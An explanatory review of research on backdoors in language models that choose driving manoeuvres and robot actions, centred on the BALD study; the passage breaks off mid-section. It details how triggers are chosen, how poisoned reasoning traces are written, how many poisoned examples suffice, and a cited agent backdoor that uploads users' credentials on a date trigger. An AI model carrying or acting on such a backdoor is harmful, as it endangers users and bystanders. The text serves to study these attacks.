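# Word, scenario and knowledge-injection backdoors in language models that choose driving manoeuvres and robot actions

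## Language models that choose actions, and what a backdoor in one is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its user expects. Early research on backdoors, around 2017 and 2018, dealt with computer vision, where the harm is typically a wrong label on a picture. Language models have since been used to choose actions, such as a car's next manoeuvre or the steps a household robot follows to wash the dishes. A backdoor in such a model can make a car speed up towards an obstacle or a robot lay a knife on a bed.

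*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports both of those outcomes in experiments on simulated cars and robots. It introduces BALD, a set of three backdoor attacks that differ in where the trigger sits. All three work through the system's decision module, the language model that reads a text description of the situation and outputs an action or a plan. A word trigger is a rare word or phrase in the instruction. A scenario trigger is a situation, such as a grey bin in the road, that is described in ordinary words in the text the model reads. In knowledge injection, the attacker places a trigger phrase in a database entry that the model retrieves in certain situations.

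### One decision, from sensors to steering

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experimental driving system that shows how the parts around a decision module fit together. The system connects an off-the-shelf language model to HighwayEnv, a simulator of multi-lane motorway traffic in which the car must keep driving without colliding. Suppose the car is in the left lane and catching up with a slower vehicle.

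The system starts with the state of the traffic, including lanes, positions and speeds. In a real car this would come from cameras and other sensors, and in HighwayEnv it comes from the simulator. A component that Wen and colleagues call the scenario descriptor writes this state out as text in a standard sentence structure, and the language model receives the current traffic state only as this text. DiLu then turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of similar descriptions, and searches a memory of past scenes for the nearest ones. Each stored scene comes with reasoning that led to a good decision.

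DiLu then assembles a prompt from standing instructions about the task and the answer format, the description of the present scene, and the retrieved examples. The language model writes the steps that lead up to its decision, called a reasoning trace, and then the decision. A decoder converts the decision into a command the simulator can carry out, such as a lane change. The car moves, the other vehicles respond, and the descriptor writes a new description for the next round.

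DiLu also updates its memory after each drive, so earlier drives affect later decisions. If a drive ends well, DiLu stores some of the decisions from that drive as examples. If the drive ends in a collision, the language model reviews the faulty decision and writes a corrected version, and DiLu stores that instead.

A household robot works in much the same way. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, the model receives a task, a list of available objects and permitted actions, and one worked example. It replies with a short program (walk to the kitchen, find the plate, pick it up), which a simulator executes. One corrupted reply can therefore control a series of movements.

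In both designs, everything passes through text. The instruction, the scene description and the retrieved examples all go into one prompt, and an attacker's trigger can reach the decision module through any of them.

### Fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation and retrieval

General-purpose language models drive poorly. When Wen and colleagues ran DiLu without its memory, it completed none of the 30-step test drives, and the median run lasted fewer than 5 steps before a collision. With 40 stored experiences, the median rose above 25 steps. Developers can improve such performance by changing the model's input or the model itself.

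Retrieval-augmented generation adds information to a model's input without changing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The system looks up similar past cases or relevant facts in a database and adds them to the input, as DiLu does with its memory. Jiao and colleagues used a standard version, in which a small language model converts sentences to vectors and the system picks the database entry whose vector is closest in direction to that of the present scene.

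Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs from one task, adjusting the weights so that the desired outputs become more probable. When every example is clean, this is benign fine-tuning. Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing power, and each task then needs its own full-sized copy of the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of matrices of weights. For one such matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA leaves $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction, which it builds from two thin matrices:

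$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$, the rank, is small. The largest GPT-3 model has square matrices 12,288 wide, with about 151 million weights each. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ together have 98,304 weights. For the whole of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores one task's adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The developer can ship that small file separately or add $BA$ into $W_0$ permanently, after which the model runs exactly as fast as the original. An attacker benefits equally, since training on poisoned examples takes no more computing resources than training on clean ones.

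### What the attacker does and wants

The threat model assumes that the attacker does the fine-tuning. The attacker trains a general model on a driving or household task with the backdoor included, then publishes it on a platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. A user who needs a model for that task finds that this one beats the general model and matches other fine-tuned ones, and installs it. The attacker can mix in as many poisoned examples as the backdoor needs, as long as the model's ordinary performance holds up.

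These assumptions give the attacker a lot of power, but they are plausible. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warned in a 2025 presentation that open models "open the door to backdoor poisoning attacks". The user's main protection is to compare models' scores, and the attacker has tuned the backdoored model to do well on that comparison. The assumptions fit models with public weights, such as LLaMA2, better than they fit GPT-3.5, because anyone can fine-tune a public model and upload the result. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service never receives the weights, so they can't upload them. A backdoored GPT-3.5 would have to reach its victims inside a product or through an account that somebody else controls, which is less anonymous.

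Jiao and colleagues give the attacker three aims and write each as a loss, a quantity that training is meant to reduce. The clean model is $M_{\theta_0}$, with weights $\theta_0$, and the backdoored model is $M_{\theta'}$, with weights $\theta'$. The input consists of worked examples $d$ and a query $q$ about the current scene, and $t$ is the trigger. The attacker wants the response $r_{\text{attack}}$, which includes the reasoning. The function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two responses are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs.

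The trigger should work. When it is present, the backdoored model's response should be the attacker's:

$$\min_{\theta',\,t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta'}(d,q,t),\ r_{\text{attack}}\big)\right]$$

Normal behaviour should not change. When the trigger is absent, the backdoored model should respond as the clean one does:

$$\min_{\theta',\,t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta'}(d,q),\ M_{\theta_0}(d,q)\big)\right]$$

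And a clean model should not react to the trigger, because a phrase that confuses every model would draw attention to itself:

$$\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta_0}(d,q,t),\ M_{\theta_0}(d,q)\big)\right]$$

Only $t$ varies in this last expression, because the attacker cannot control anyone else's clean model and can only choose a trigger that has no effect on such a model.

The last condition suits a rare phrase much better than a scenario. A clean model should ignore a nonsense phrase but change its decision when there is a bin in the middle of the road. For a scenario trigger, stealth therefore has to mean that the situation looks ordinary and that the backdoor stays inactive in situations that merely resemble the trigger.

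The attack success rate and clean accuracy measure the first two aims. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of correct decisions on inputs without the trigger. It is a looser test than the corresponding expression because it compares the model's decisions with an answer key rather than with the clean model's decisions. Two models can both get 36 out of 50 scenes right but make mistakes on different scenes.

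For the attack to work, the attacker must publish the model and the trigger must then appear while the system is running. The three attacks differ considerably in what this second condition requires.

| Attack | What the attacker changes at run time | Access the attacker needs | What switches the backdoor on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word trigger | The text of the prompt | Write access to the prompt inside the running system | A rare word or phrase |
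| Scenario trigger | The physical scene, for instance by placing an object in the road | None inside the system | A situation that the description reports |
| Knowledge injection | An entry in the database | Limited access to the database | A situation that brings up the entry, together with the phrase in it |

An attacker who can write into a car's prompt while it drives has already broken into the car, and could do harm without a backdoor, for example by falsifying the distances in the description. The word trigger is therefore the least practical of the three, and Jiao and colleagues treat it partly as groundwork for the others. A scenario trigger needs no break-in and may occur by chance with no attacker nearby. Jiao and colleagues also class knowledge injection as free of intrusion at run time. This seems to slightly understate the attack's difficulty, because somebody has to get a poisoned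 entry into the database, and how hard that is depends on who else may write to it.

### Test beds and models

The experiments use simulated or recorded settings of increasing complexity. In the simplest, the model chooses between two lanes in HighwayEnv. The description gives the time to collision in each lane, which is the number of seconds before the car would hit the vehicle ahead, and the rule is to pick the lane with the longer time. The attacker wants the model to pick the other lane. A program generates the descriptions from a template, so the correct answers are unambiguous and can be computed from the two times.

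The street scenes are harder, and most come from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from real city driving. Jiao and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to generate images of situations that such recordings seldom contain, which gave them 42 scenes with a grey bin in front of the car. GPT-4 turned the images into text. The decision module then chooses among five actions: move one lane to the left, move one lane to the right, carry on, speed up or slow down. The attacker wants the module to make the car speed up towards the obstacle.

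The third setting is VirtualHome, a simulated flat with a kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom, where the model plans chores such as putting a glass in a cupboard. The attacker wants a knife on the bed, and the attack counts as a success if the knife ends up there, whether or not the chore gets done.

Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and, with LoRA, Meta's LLaMA2-7B. They used only GPT-3.5 for the household tasks. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions, and 6 January 2027 as the day the last existing customers lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs. Google withdrew the PaLM2 text and chat models on 21 April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*. Outsiders can count on repeating the experiments only with LLaMA2-7B, because anyone with a copy of its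 weights can keep running it.

The surrounding system design is also dated. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a shift in driving research from separate modules for perception, prediction and planning towards single models that take in camera images and language together. The robotics equivalent is the vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into movement commands. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the starting position of a robot arm as the trigger and reports attack success above 90% on five such models. BALD's exact percentages therefore describe systems that are being replaced, but the idea of using an ordinary physical circumstance as a trigger has carried over to the newer ones.

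### What fine-tuning buys

The threat model depends on users having a reason to want a fine-tuned model. If a general model worked well enough, few people would download a stranger's fine-tuned version. Jiao and colleagues checked whether users have such a reason by measuring accuracy before and after benign fine-tuning.

| Model | Lane choice in HighwayEnv, before → after | nuScenes street scenes, before → after |
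|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68.8% → 100% | 48% → 72% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.9% → 100% | 50% → 70% |
| PaLM2 | 61.3% → 99.2% | 66% → 74% |

Retrieval without fine-tuning helped less, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy to 77.4% on the lane choice and 60% on the street scenes. It lowered LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on the street scenes to 2%, because the model could not handle the longer input and stopped answering in the required format. After fine-tuning, the same model with retrieval reached 74%.

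There was therefore a real reason to fine-tune these models, but it is doubtful how far that reason applies to others. The lane task only requires a model to say which of two numbers is larger. LLaMA2-7B's 41.9% is worse than random guessing, which suggests a problem with the procedure or the answer format more than with driving. Current general models would very probably get this task right without extra training. Fine-tuning may still help on harder driving tasks, but a two-lane choice cannot show whether it does.

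The evidence is weaker still for household chores. After benign fine-tuning, the GPT model's success rate over three runs went from 0.37 (spread 0.06) to 0.40 (spread 0.17). Partial success, which gives credit for meeting some of a task's goals, went from 0.66 to 0.70. The 0.03 difference in success rate is too small, given these spreads, to support Jiao and colleagues' reading that the results are in line with the driving ones.

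### How good the test data are

Clean accuracy on street scenes was measured on 50 nuScenes scenes, so each scene counts for two percentage points. GPT-3.5's rise from 48% to 72% is a rise from 24 correct answers to 36. Standard 95% intervals run from about 35% to 61% for the 48% figure and from about 58% to 83% for the 72% figure. The improvement is probably real, since both measurements used the same scenes, but its size is uncertain. Any claim that a backdoored model behaves like a clean one on these scenes would have to rest on differences of two or four points, which amount to one or two scenes.

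GPT-4 wrote the answer key. It also wrote the descriptions, using the first few frames of each recording and a speed and navigation instruction that Jiao and colleagues drew at random. The human driver's behaviour cannot be used to check the answers, because that driver was travelling at a different speed and perhaps to a different place. Three people independently answered 10 of the 50 cases. They agreed with one another on all ten and with GPT-4 on nine; in the remaining case, GPT-4 chose to slow down where all three people would have carried on. This is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate of agreement could be as low as 60%.

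In that small sample, GPT-4's answer was "slow down" in six of the ten scenes. If the other forty scenes are similar, a model that always answered "slow down" would score about 60%, which is higher than GPT-3.5 scored before fine-tuning and not very far below its score afterwards. GPT-4 also supplied the answers for the training scenes, so fine-tuning may have partly taught GPT-3.5 to copy GPT-4's tendencies in choosing among the five actions, which would raise its test score.

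Jiao and colleagues list the same 50 nuScenes scenes as the source for their clean training set and their tests of attack success and false alarms. A language model edited the scene descriptions to add the bin or something resembling it, and otherwise kept them as close to the original as possible. This isolates the effect of the trigger, but it further weakens the tests, because the model had seen the surroundings in training and no camera had to detect a real bin. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists BALD as a simulation study, while some neighbouring entries include trials on real robots.

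The household experiments are even smaller, with ten tasks from an earlier study by other researchers. Six of the ten involve the kitchen, which was also the scenario trigger, so a model with that backdoor would have abandoned most of the tasks to fetch the knife. For this attack only, Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4 write 19 separate tasks outside the kitchen. They defined success as reaching the final state that GPT-4's own programs reached in the simulator. The scenario-triggered model scored 0.67 on those tasks, against 0.40 for the benign model on the original ten, and Jiao and colleagues rightly warn that the two figures are not comparable.

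## Word triggers: a rare phrase in the instruction

The simplest of the three BALD attacks adds the phrase "in Arcane parlance" to the decision module's input text. The phrase, which means roughly "in obscure speech", has nothing to do with driving or housework, so an ordinary instruction would almost never contain it. When the phrase appears, a backdoored model picks the more dangerous lane, speeds up on a city street or abandons a chore to fetch a knife.

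Attacks of this kind began with text classifiers. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) planted meaningless strings such as "cf" in a language model as triggers that could still work after a victim fine-tuned the model to judge reviews or detect spam. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2021) compared triggers made of altered characters, inserted words and whole sentences. A triggered classifier only has to output one wrong label, but a decision module also writes out reasons for its choice, so the attacker has to supply those too.

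### How the attacker picks a phrase

Jiao and colleagues choose the phrase before they change any weights. They use in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt. Testing a phrase this way takes a few queries, whereas testing it by fine-tuning would require a training run for each phrase.

To find a trigger, the attacker asks a language model for a rare phrase that has little connection to the task and does not change the answer. The attacker then inserts the phrase into worked examples and tries another if a clean model no longer answers as before. Jiao and colleagues took this method from *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an attack on models that solve arithmetic and common-sense problems. *BadChain* also tested an emoticon as a trigger, but a spelling check could catch it, while a phrase made of real words would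 pass.

It is unclear how much searching went into BALD's trigger phrase, "In arcane parlance". *BadChain* had already shown it as a model's suggestion in a figure illustrating the method, and Jiao and colleagues use it for both cars and robots. They report no comparison with other phrases, so their results don't show whether the trials found a better trigger than a random pick would have.

Jiao and colleagues checked whether clean models ignore the phrase by measuring each model's accuracy with and without it. On the lane choice, the difference was at most 4.8 percentage points. On the 50 street scenes, it reached 10 points (five scenes) for the original GPT-3.5 and 8 points (four scenes) for PaLM2 after benign fine-tuning. They call the impact very limited. With so few scenes, the differences could be chance. A model's answers can also change even if its accuracy doesn't, and comparing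 its answers to each scene with and without the phrase would show this.

### Is in-context learning a rehearsal for fine-tuning?

Jiao and colleagues justify the trials by citing research that treats in-context learning as an implicit form of fine-tuning. The argument starts from a single layer of a neural network, a matrix $W_0$ that multiplies its input. Gradient descent, the standard training method, corrects the matrix a little for each training example. After training, the layer's output for a new input $q$ is

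$$Wq = W_0q + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top q)$$

where $x_i$ is the input in training example $i$ and $e_i$ is the correction that the error on this example called for. The number $x_i^\top q$ measures how similar the new input is to the old one, so each example contributes its correction in proportion to that similarity. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its prompt, computes a sum of nearly the same form:

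$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q)$$

Here the model computes the vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$ from each earlier piece of text. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) sets out this correspondence. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argues that worked examples in a prompt therefore act like small updates to the weights.

The resemblance is looser in real language models. Their attention rescales the similarities so that they add up to one, which breaks the exact match. Also, $e_i$ comes from a measured error, while $v_i$ need not be a correction of any error. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) compared the two processes in LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of one of the BALD models. The two processes changed the model's output in different ways and were not equally sensitive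 to the order of the examples. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2024) found that untrained models, which cannot learn in context, got similarity scores comparable to those that earlier work had offered as evidence.

The attack hardly depends on who is right. The attacker needs a phrase that a clean model ignores, and can check this directly by adding the phrase to some prompts. Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can then attach a behaviour to almost any phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) succeeded with three Latin-sounding words. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes models trained to answer "Sure" when a trigger such as "xylophone" appears. The choice of trigger did not visibly affect how the models responded to it, but it seemed to affect how erratically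 they said "Sure" without it, mainly when there were fewer than 100 poisoned examples. The choice of phrase therefore probably matters more for stealth than for success.

### The lane choice, step by step

After choosing the phrase, the attacker fine-tunes the model on a mix of clean and poisoned examples. Each poisoned example contains the phrase, reasoning that appeals to it, and the wrong action. Jiao and colleagues print one for the two-lane motorway. It illustrates the training data and is not an actual answer from a fine-tuned model, but it shows what the model learns to write.

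The car is in the left lane, where the time to collision is 1.2 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds in the right lane. Under its standing instructions, the model should choose the lane with the longer time, so the right lane is correct. The trigger phrase comes directly after the words "left lane" in the description.

The reasoning has the same three steps as in the clean examples:

1. Both lanes are available, which is true.
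2. A clean trace would now compare 4.2 with 1.2. The poisoned trace mentions neither number. It appeals to an "Arcane parlance rule", claims that the left lane has the longer time to collision, and adds that the left lane is always the safe choice.
3. The car should therefore take the left lane.

The car stays behind a vehicle that it would hit in 1.2 seconds. The only error is in step 2, and the decision follows from it because a language model generates each word based on the words before it. If step 2 had compared the numbers correctly, the model would have had to contradict its own reasoning to choose the left lane.

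An attacker who can only change the prompt needs such a false step. Xiang and colleagues tested rival attacks without the planted reasoning step, and none succeeded more than 18.3% of the time. The step may be unnecessary when the attacker can fine-tune the model. Souly and colleagues' poisoned examples went straight from question to answer and still worked, although their tasks did not ask for written reasoning. Jiao and colleagues did not test a version without the false step.

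The example doesn't show which rule the model learns. The model could learn to go left whenever it reads the phrase, to choose whichever lane the phrase follows, or to choose the lane with the shorter time. All three rules give the same answer here but would give different answers in other traffic.

The household version works the same way, except that the model writes its reasoning as comments in its program. The attacker adds the phrase to the name of a chore, such as throwing away a lime. The model then writes comments about an "Arcane-parlance plan" and, below them, commands to carry a knife to the bed. Anyone who read the comments would see that something was wrong, but the simulator only carries out the commands.

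### Success rates

All three models did what the attacker wanted on every triggered input in both driving tests. The table also compares their clean accuracy with that of benignly fine-tuned models.

| Model | Attack success, both driving tests | Clean accuracy on lane choice, backdoored (benign) | Clean accuracy on street scenes, backdoored (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 99.2% (100%) | 74% (72%) |
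| LLaMA2-7B | 100% | 100% (100%) | 74% (70%) |
| PaLM2 | 100% | 96.8% (99.2%) | 72% (74%) |

On the street scenes, the backdoored and benign models differ by one or two scenes out of 50, and sometimes the backdoored model scores higher, so a user who compared their scores would have no reason to prefer the benign one.

On household chores, attack success was 1.00. The backdoored model completed 0.47 of the ordinary chores (spread 0.06), against the benign model's 0.40.

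The perfect scores come from small tests. Fifty successes in 50 street scenes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 93%, and ten successes in ten chores are compatible with a rate as low as 69%. The tests were also easy for the attacker, because the full phrase appeared in the kind of prompt the model had seen in training. Still, scenario triggers did worse under similar conditions, so word triggers do work better, even if their true success rate is a little below 100%.

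### How much poisoned data it takes

Jiao and colleagues also tested the attack with 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10% of the examples poisoned. At 7.5%, the attack success rate was close to 100% for both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-7B. They conclude that language models are extremely vulnerable to this attack even when only a small proportion of examples is poisoned.

They report the percentage of poisoned examples but not the number, and later work suggests that the number matters more. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, one of the BALD models, to switch from English to German when the input contained a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest. They found the same pattern when they trained models from scratch. 250 poisoned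 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the GPT-3.5 experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the attack success rate, with $n$ for the size of the training set and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

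As $\beta$ grows, the exponent $0.9^{\beta}$ shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. To keep success at 80% while the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples. The formula is more reliable for this ratio than for the absolute counts, because with the constants as printed it gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the experiments needed. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas would fit the data.

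These findings make the 7.5% figure hard to interpret. In a training set of 1,000 examples, it would mean 75 poisoned examples, within the range that Souly and colleagues found for the same model. For street scenes, Jiao and colleagues list 50 recordings for clean training and another 50 for the word-trigger poison. If the test used those, with one example per recording, 7.5% would be about four examples. An attack that worked with four poisoned examples would be far more alarming than one that used 75, but the two studies would be hard to compare, because Jiao and colleagues showed the model each example several times, rather than once as Souly and colleagues did.

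The number of poisoned examples needed also varies with the training method and the behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 needed between 20 and 90, depending on how strongly each example adjusted the weights. *The 'Sure' Trap* puts the threshold at about 50 for models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed many more to train an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, to secretly upload the user's passwords and keys whenever the system date fell in 2026. In 161 training runs, the agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data. Near the threshold, the result depended partly on chance, with success rates from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

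Choosing between two lanes or five actions in a driving decision seems closer to switching languages than to writing an extra command beside a legitimate one. If so, the number for a word trigger should be nearer 50 than 750, but nobody has measured it for a driving model.

Clean data may matter more than these studies suggest. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports how often models answered "Michael" in German after training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. When the size of the training set was fixed, the rate rose and then fell as the proportion of poison increased, so some clean data made the attack stronger. A large amount of clean data weakened the attack when there were 500 poisoned examples, but with 1,500, each run's highest rate stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean examples. A developer could therefore add clean data to weaken the effect of a small number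 of poisoned examples, but could not rely on this against a larger number.

This matters most for an attacker who slips examples into somebody else's training data, for instance as a contractor helping to write it. Knowing that 99.9% of a large dataset is clean gives the developer little reassurance, because the remaining 0.1% can be enough to plant a backdoor. The BALD attacker controls the whole training set, and risks using too many poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the backdoor usually stayed tied to its trigger as long as poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones; 31 of 36 such models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit, and a user would soon notice the others misbehaving.

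### If the attacker can already edit the prompt

Jiao and colleagues tried *BadChain*, an attack that changes only the prompt and had done well elsewhere. Their test indirectly answers the objection that an attacker with access to the prompt needs no backdoor. *BadChain* adds a trigger, a false reasoning step and a wrong answer to some of the worked examples in the prompt, then adds the trigger to the user's question. In one set of tests, the false step multiplied the correct answer to an arithmetic problem by 2.1. Averaged over six sets of reasoning problems, *BadChain* succeeded 85.1% of the time on GPT-3.5, 76.6% on Llama2, 87.1% on PaLM2 and 97.0% on GPT-4.

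*BadChain* succeeded 5.6% to 48.4% of the time against the fine-tuned driving models and 20% of the time on household chores. It also cut the household robot's success on ordinary chores from 40% to 17%. Jiao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more robust to attacks through the prompt.

The attack on the lane choice was even weaker than its success rates suggest. There are only two lanes, so every wrong answer counts as a success, including errors the model would make without the trigger.

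| Model under *BadChain* | Lane choices not correct, without trigger | Attack success, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 21.0% | 48.4% |
| PaLM2 | 16.1% | 5.6% |

About 21 points of LLaMA2-7B's 48.4% could be errors it would have made anyway. PaLM2 chose the wrong lane less often with the trigger than expected from its error rate without the trigger, so the attack seems to have had no effect on it. On the street scenes, *BadChain* reached 22% on GPT-3.5, 26% on LLaMA2-7B and 10% on PaLM2.

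The reason *BadChain* failed is less clear. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned the models and changed the task from the original experiments, and they report no test of *BadChain* on driving tasks without fine-tuning. The low success rates may therefore be partly due to the task. The models were also old, and Xiang and colleagues had their highest success on GPT-4, the most capable model they tested, so a newer decision module might follow poisoned examples more readily.

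Even if fine-tuning does protect against *BadChain*, the objection stands, because *BadChain* is a needlessly difficult way to exploit access to a prompt. It has to keep the model's behaviour normal until the trigger appears and then change it through examples. An attacker who can edit the prompt at the moment of the attack could instead swap the two times in the lane example, so that the left lane shows 4.2 seconds and the right lane 1.2. A clean model would apply its rule correctly and choose the left lane. Fine-tuned models almost never get this rule wrong, so the swap should work about as often as the backdoor. Jiao and colleagues did not test it.

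The comparison could have a different result for the household robot. An attacker with access to its prompt could replace the chore with a request to put a knife on the bed. The benign model might fail at this request, since it failed at most of its ordinary chores, while the backdoored model never failed. But moving one object is simpler than most of those chores, so a test might show no difference between the two models.

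The backdoor has a clearer advantage when the attacker can add words to the prompt but cannot change the measurements. For example, a car's distance measurements might reach the prompt through a protected channel, while a passenger's spoken request enters the same prompt as plain text. A few odd words in the request could then trigger the backdoor even though every distance in the car's records was correct. This attack should be compared with a plain request to take the left lane, which a clean model might obey or refuse. Jiao and colleagues did not measure that either. Text retrieved from a database can also contain the trigger phrase. A filter that removes odd words can sometimes block the trigger.

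An attacker can also avoid the objection by choosing a trigger that will appear in the prompt anyway. Pallakonda and colleagues, like BALD, assume an attacker who publishes a model and waits, but theirs has no access to the prompt. Their trigger is a date in 2026, which the system itself writes into the prompt. Their backdoored agents uploaded the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of requests with earlier dates. A decision module whose prompt included the date would be vulnerable to the same attack, so a developer cannot rule out word triggers just by keeping outsiders away from the prompt.

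## Scenario triggers: an object or place in the description

A decision module needs a description of its surroundings, and an attacker can use that description to deliver the trigger. If someone leaves a grey bin in the road, the car's sensors and scenario descriptor should add a mention of the bin to the prompt.

Jiao and colleagues describe this attack as the reverse of alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. Part of that training teaches chat models to answer most requests but refuse harmful ones. The models learn when and how to refuse from examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. The attacker uses the same method to teach a harmful exception instead of a protective one, without the user's knowledge, by pairing descriptions of the chosen situation with a harmful action and other descriptions with the correct one.

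A simple text search can find a word trigger, but a scenario trigger such as a grey bin can be described in many ways, from "a grey bin stands in the lane" to "a small grey container blocks the road ahead". The attacker can't list them all and has to rely on the model to generalise from examples. The backdoor can fail to activate when the bin is present, or activate when it is absent.

### How the attacker makes the examples

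Jiao and colleagues defined their grey-bin scenes for the CARLA simulator in Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes. Each run of a Scenic program produces a new scene with the features the program specifies, here a grey bin in front of the car, while other details can vary.

GPT-4 wrote a description, some reasoning and a decision from images of each scene. The random speeds and navigation instructions added variety, because without them GPT-4 tended to keep the car in its lane or slow it down.

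A language model then poisons these harmless examples by changing the decision to speeding up and rewriting the reasoning to lead to that decision. It leaves the scene description unchanged. Jiao and colleagues used 42 of these poisoned examples, along with 21 near misses, such as a scene with a blue bin. In the near misses, the decision stays safe and the reasoning follows a different template.

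Jiao and colleagues avoid the simpler method of pasting one openly malicious explanation into every example. They do so because earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmful text can weaken a model's safety training in general, and a driving model that also started answering dangerous requests would attract attention. This reason is plausible, but they did not check whether the model still refuses such requests after training on their rewritten examples.

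There is better evidence that pasting in the same text makes a backdoor hard to control. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models that take camera images and text together. They compared pasting in a fixed sentence with having a language model rewrite each answer to suit its image. With a football as the trigger and sudden acceleration as the harmful action, the fixed sentence gave a higher attack success rate, 97.3% against 65.2%. But the model also chose to accelerate in 82.7% of images without a football, compared with 0.5% for the rewritten answers, and a user would notice this almost at once. Ni and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to repeat the sentence whatever the image showed.

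Later work automates more of the process. In *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent invents triggers, writes poisoned examples and checks whether they sound natural, revising them up to three times. One trigger is the expression "fast food", which makes the backdoored model recommend a particular restaurant chain. The expression fits the text where it appears, just as a grey bin fits a street scene.

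Li and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on product recommendations in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attack succeeded 63% to 74% of the time with 50 poisoned examples and 94% to 96% with 200. BALD used only 42 examples, so a larger set might have made its scenario trigger more reliable. The size of any improvement can't be predicted from these results, because recommending a restaurant is too different from choosing a driving manoeuvre.

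### A grey bin in the road

Jiao and colleagues print one model's complete response to the grey bin. The car is on a multi-lane city street with roadworks along one side and other vehicles nearby. The left-turn lane is clear, and the grey bin stands directly in the car's path. The navigation instruction is to stay in the lane and go straight on.

The model first writes that there is a bin and that a special rule applies, in wording that would reveal the backdoor to any reader. It then writes that the usual response might be to report a navigation error or ask a human for help, but that this could be an exercise in managing speed. Its output ends with the conclusion that the car should accelerate slightly to get past the obstacle safely while following its instructions.

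This reasoning is fluent but makes no sense. Nothing in the description suggests an exercise, and a car can't get past an object in its lane by accelerating towards it. The reasoning in the word-trigger example left out the two times to collision that would have exposed the mistake, whereas here the model mentions the danger and then gives a reason to ignore it. In another printed example, the reason is that the car should keep traffic moving, which suggests that the particular argument matters little once the model has recognised the bin.

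Jiao and colleagues list crashing into obstacles as the backdoor behaviour, but for these street scenes they measured only the model's decision to speed up, which might lead to a crash. The scenes come from recordings, so no simulator works out whether the car would hit anything.

In some test scenes, the bin may not have been in the way. One of the four sample sentences in the instructions for adding it to the descriptions places it on the right side of the road. Driving faster past a bin at the roadside can be reasonable, but it would still count as a successful attack. Jiao and colleagues do not report how many scenes used this wording.

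### A plan that enters the kitchen

For the household robot, the trigger is a place. In the printed example, the robot's task is to put a dish in the sink. The model writes a normal program in which the robot walks to the kitchen, picks up a plate, finds the sink and puts the plate in it.

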